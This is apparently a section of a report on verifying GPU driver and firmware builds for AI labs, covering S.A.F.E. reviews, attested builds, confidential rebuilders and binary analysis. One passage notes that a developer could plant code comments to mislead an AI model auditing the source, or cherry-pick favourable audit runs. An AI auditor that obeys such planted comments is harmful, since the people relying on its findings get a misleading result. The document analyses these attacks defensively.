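The OCP S.A.F.E. short report identifies the firmware by its version and hash, so a third party can hash a firmware file from a lab's server and look for a matching report. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes the short report as digitally signed and the full report as confidential.

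A published S.A.F.E. report may look like stronger evidence than it is. According to Kondziela and colleagues, the review has no pass or fail result, and the report only confirms that a review took place under a common approach. Yet Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* calls a reviewed device an "approved product" and offers the vendor logos to display. A companion set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. could make the reports stronger evidence because, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a reviewer who tests against it can confirm compliance.

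The vendor also decides whether to publish the review report. If a GPU has no published report, a third party can't tell whether nobody reviewed its firmware or the vendor withheld a result it disliked. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor supplied too little information, but outsiders may not learn of the refusal.

The process Kondziela and colleagues describe doesn't include a rebuild, which is its main weakness for detecting tampering. A reviewer could so read clean source code and then publish the hash of a file that contains an implant. Keysight's *OCP SAFE Security Evaluation* says the company typically asks for build artifacts as well as source code, so some reviewers may compare the two.

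NCC Group's (2023) review of Caliptra, an open-source security component that chip makers build into their processors, gives an idea of the effort involved. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it, then found one new problem when they retested the fixes. A GPU's firmware is much larger and would take longer to review. Later reviews should be quicker, because the vendor tells the reviewer what has changed since the last one.

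### Rebuilders under confidentiality agreements

A vendor could also give its source code and build instructions to several outside organizations, which would build the driver on their own machines and each publish only a signed hash of the result. If the hashes match that of the shipped file, a third party has good evidence against a build-system attack like the one on SolarWinds, without reading any code.

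This needs a reproducible build, which Huawei lacked. The rebuilders must also receive the same source that the inspectors read, or a dishonest vendor could give each group a different version. To prevent this, the rebuilders could publish hashes of both the source and the driver, and the inspectors could sign the same source hash.

The doubt about source access in SLSA is most convincing here, because each rebuilder holds a complete copy of the code. Using three rebuilders adds three places where the code could be stolen.

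### Building inside attested hardware

An attestable build gives evidence about a single build, so nobody has to repeat it. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, use the kind of hardware that protects confidential virtual machines (VMs):

1. A server starts a new VM from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small trusted program in the VM opens a sandbox, an isolated area with limited privileges. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash.
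3. The sandbox runs the vendor's build and reports the hash of the finished artifact.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's measurement, the source hash and the artifact hash.
5. The statement goes into a transparency log, where customers can check it.

The trusted program accepts the source hash only once and records it before any of the vendor's build scripts run. Build scripts can run almost any code, so without the sandbox a malicious script could replace the recorded hash.

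Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. Building 11 projects one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the protected VM, about 14% longer. A more secure sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. Each build also needed about 42 seconds to start. These delays are small for a driver that a vendor releases once a month.

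Hugenroth and colleagues think the method would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. That seems right, because SUNSPOT needed to read and change files on the build server, and the hardware keeps the server's other software out of the VM. Unlike SLSA Level 3, an attestable build would also let outsiders detect a change to the image used to create new build machines, because the change would alter a measurement that anyone can check.

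The intruders could still have added their code to the source repository. This would have changed the source hash, but so does every release, so the change wouldn't have alarmed anyone. Somebody therefore has to read the source that the hash identifies. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors record signed approvals of particular source versions in the same log. This would have helped in Banbury even though Huawei's builds weren't repeatable, because the specialists could have signed the source hash and used the build record to link it to the binary.

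The prototype assumed that the source code was not secret. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that keeps it secret. The vendor checks the VM's attestation report, then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM, so the server's owner can't read it. The vendor can also prove that a build used a particular library without revealing the others. A reviewer could have used such a proof to check the altered ffmpeg.dll in 3CX's app, if the file was altered before the build fetched it.

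Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which makes Kettle, but they acknowledge that Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox. They regard one as additional protection, but without it a malicious build script may have a better chance of interfering with the record.

Attested builds also depend on the chip maker and on the physical security of the machine. Kettle isn't designed to stop physical attacks like DDRop, so the build machine should be in a data center that neither the vendor nor the lab controls. If the driver is reproducible, the vendor can also build it on processors from several chip makers and compare the results. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that customers then need only one of those chip makers to be trustworthy.

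*Zero-knowledge compilation* would rely on a mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware. Whoever runs the compiler produces a proof that a specific compiler turned a specific source file into a specific binary, and others can check the proof without recompiling the code. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores this approach. Generating such a proof usually takes far more computation than the original task, so proving the compilation of a GPU driver would be demanding.

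### Auditing source code without revealing it

Protected hardware can also run automated checks on private source code. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, assumes that the developer may be malicious and doesn't want to reveal either the source or the finished program. Let *S* be the source code, *C* the build settings and *B* the finished program. The developer provides two hardware-signed records:

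- the build record contains H(*S*), H(*C*) and the measurement *m*(*B*)
- the audit record contains H(*S*), H(*C*), the audit settings and the audit result.

The running machine reports its measurement, *m*. The third party checks that H(*S*) and H(*C*) match in both records and that *m* = *m*(*B*). If so, the running program was built from the source that the tools examined. The build and audit programs must be open to inspection, or the third party would have to trust whoever supplied them.

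The audit could include an AI model that checks the source for suspicious code. The vendor would keep its source code private, and the third party would see the model's instructions and findings. But Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones. This matters especially for AI models because they can give different answers to the same question. The third party should therefore choose the model and instructions itself and ask for a record of every attempt. A malicious developer could also write code comments to mislead the model.

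Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that finds common security mistakes in Python code, inside Intel hardware. The prototype shows that the records can be produced, but not that any existing tool could find a well-hidden backdoor in a driver.

### Analyzing the shipped file

A third party can examine the file that customers receive without the vendor's source code, but it may need permission because licenses for closed software often forbid reverse engineering. Analysts use a decompiler to turn machine code into rough source code. They can then compare a release with the previous one and ask the vendor about any changes that the release notes don't explain.

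AI tools have made reverse engineering much less work. Language models can suggest names for unlabeled functions, explain what they do and connect related pieces of code, and several copies can work on different parts of a driver at once. The third party can therefore examine far more of a release than a few human analysts could.

A clean result is still weak evidence. A decompiler loses information about what the programmer meant, and a subtle flaw in memory handling can work as a backdoor without looking like one. An attacker can also run the same AI tools before release and rewrite the malicious code until the tools no longer detect it. A positive finding, like FireEye's discovery of the SolarWinds backdoor, is more useful because analysts can test it and show it to others.

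### What each arrangement would have caught

The table applies the five arrangements to the earlier attacks. xz-utils was open source, so its column is a guide to how well each arrangement would handle a trusted insider at a closed-source vendor. The judgments are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Arrangement | What the third party sees | Whom it still has to trust | SolarWinds | 3CX | xz-utils |
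|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform audit | Build machines, settings and access logs | The vendor's staff between visits | Only if the timing was right | Only if the timing was right | No |
| Source inspection and supervised rebuild | Source code and a fresh build | The inspectors and the compiler | Yes | Yes, with libraries from the official project | Possibly |
| Confidential rebuilders | Signed hashes | The rebuilders and whoever supplied the source | Yes | Yes, with libraries from the official project | No |
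| Attested build | A hardware-signed record | The chip maker and whoever checked the source | Probably | Only if somebody compared the library hashes | No, without source inspection |
| Binary analysis | The shipped file | The analysts and their tools | Possibly | Probably, by comparison with public libraries | Possibly |

Source inspection is the only arrangement that directly addresses a malicious insider, but its success depends on what the inspectors notice. An attested build costs less per release and reveals less of the vendor's code. With both, the inspectors' findings would apply to the exact file that customers receive.

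### Verifying one driver release

Suppose Orrin Graphics, the fictional vendor, releases a driver every month and agrees to outside verification of version 7.3.0. Orrin builds the driver on attested hardware at an independent data center. Six inspectors not employed by Orrin read the driver's source code in a secure room at Orrin's offices. The table shows who holds each record.

| Record | Who holds it | What the third party gets |
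|---|---|---|
| Source code and change history | Orrin | The source hash |
| Compiler, dependencies and build instructions | Orrin and the build machine | Hashes to compare with public copies, where these exist |
| Build record | Public transparency log | The full record |
| Inspection findings | Inspectors and Orrin | A signed statement that names the source hash |
| Driver package | Orrin's download server | The file |
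| Disk image and server list | Lab | Both, in confidence |
| Attestation reports | Lab | The original signed reports |

The third party first checks the hardware's signature on the build record and compares the build image's measurement with the published value. It then confirms that the build record and the inspectors' statement name the same source hash. Finally, it hashes the driver package that the lab downloaded and compares the result with the artifact hash in the build record. Orrin keeps its own signature in a separate file, so the two hashes should match.

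These checks are fast enough for monthly releases. In tests by Hugenroth and colleagues, Clang, a very large program, took 79 minutes to build with the more secure sandbox. The signature and hash checks take seconds.

Reading the code is much slower. Suppose version 7.3.0 changes 40,000 lines and an inspector reads 300 lines an hour (both figures are illustrative). Reading the changes takes about 133 hours, or almost three working days for a team of six, which fits the schedule. But if the whole driver has 3 million lines, the same team needs about 208 working days for its first full review, and Orrin will release nine or ten more versions in that time. Until the review is complete, the inspectors can vouch for recent changes but not for the older code. AI tools could help them decide what to read first.

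The lab might have to install an urgent security fix before anybody has read the code, and an attacker could wait for such a release. Orrin could limit emergency versions to the fix itself, so that the inspectors have only a few hundred lines to read and can finish the same day.

The lab must then prove it installed version 7.3.0. Because the GPU's report may leave out the operating system's driver, the lab uses confidential VMs whose launch measurement covers the entire disk. The third party confirms that the disk image contains the verified driver, calculates the expected measurement from that image, and compares it with each server's report. The attested build should also produce the reference values for the GPU's firmware.

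Checking only a sample of servers would be risky. If 50 of the lab's 5,000 servers run an altered driver, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them about 5% of the time. If only one server is altered, the sample will miss it 94% of the time, and one server may be enough to steal a decryption key. The process is automatic, so the third party might as well check them all.

The lab could also leave a server off its list. To detect this, the third party can compare the list with purchase records and with the device certificates in the attestation reports. If a key server releases the decryption key only to machines that have passed the check, an unlisted server can't load the weights.

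### Secrecy and cost

Vendors have good reasons to keep driver code private. Competitors could learn from it how the hardware works and how engineers have tuned it, and attackers could search it for flaws. Vendors may also lack the right to show outsiders code they license from other companies.

The right arrangement can address some of these concerns. Inspectors can work on the vendor's premises without taking copies away, and attested builds reveal only hashes. S.A.F.E. also suggests that some hardware makers will let outsiders read private code under contract, so SLSA's "unacceptable" doesn't apply to every vendor. Code that the vendor licenses from someone else may need separate permission from its owner.

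A vendor might also distrust the inspectors. The NCSC, which guided the work in Banbury, is part of an intelligence agency that also hacks foreign computer systems, and such an agency might prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret. Using private inspectors from more than one country would reduce this risk, as would a contract that requires the inspectors to report every flaw to the vendor immediately.

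The cost of verification depends mostly on how much code people have to read. A permanent team of six specialists would probably cost a few million dollars a year, which a large GPU vendor could afford but the maker of a minor management tool could not. Attested builds should be much cheaper to run. Hugenroth and colleagues typically changed fewer than ten lines of a project's workflow file to use their prototype with GitHub Actions, though moving a GPU vendor's private build system would take far more work.

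Vendors may also fear that a published review will draw attention to flaws they haven't fixed. S.A.F.E. avoids this by leaving publication to the vendor, but a missing report is then hard to interpret. A lab's contract could instead require the vendor to disclose when a review took place and which firmware hash it covered, while keeping the details confidential until the fixes are ready.
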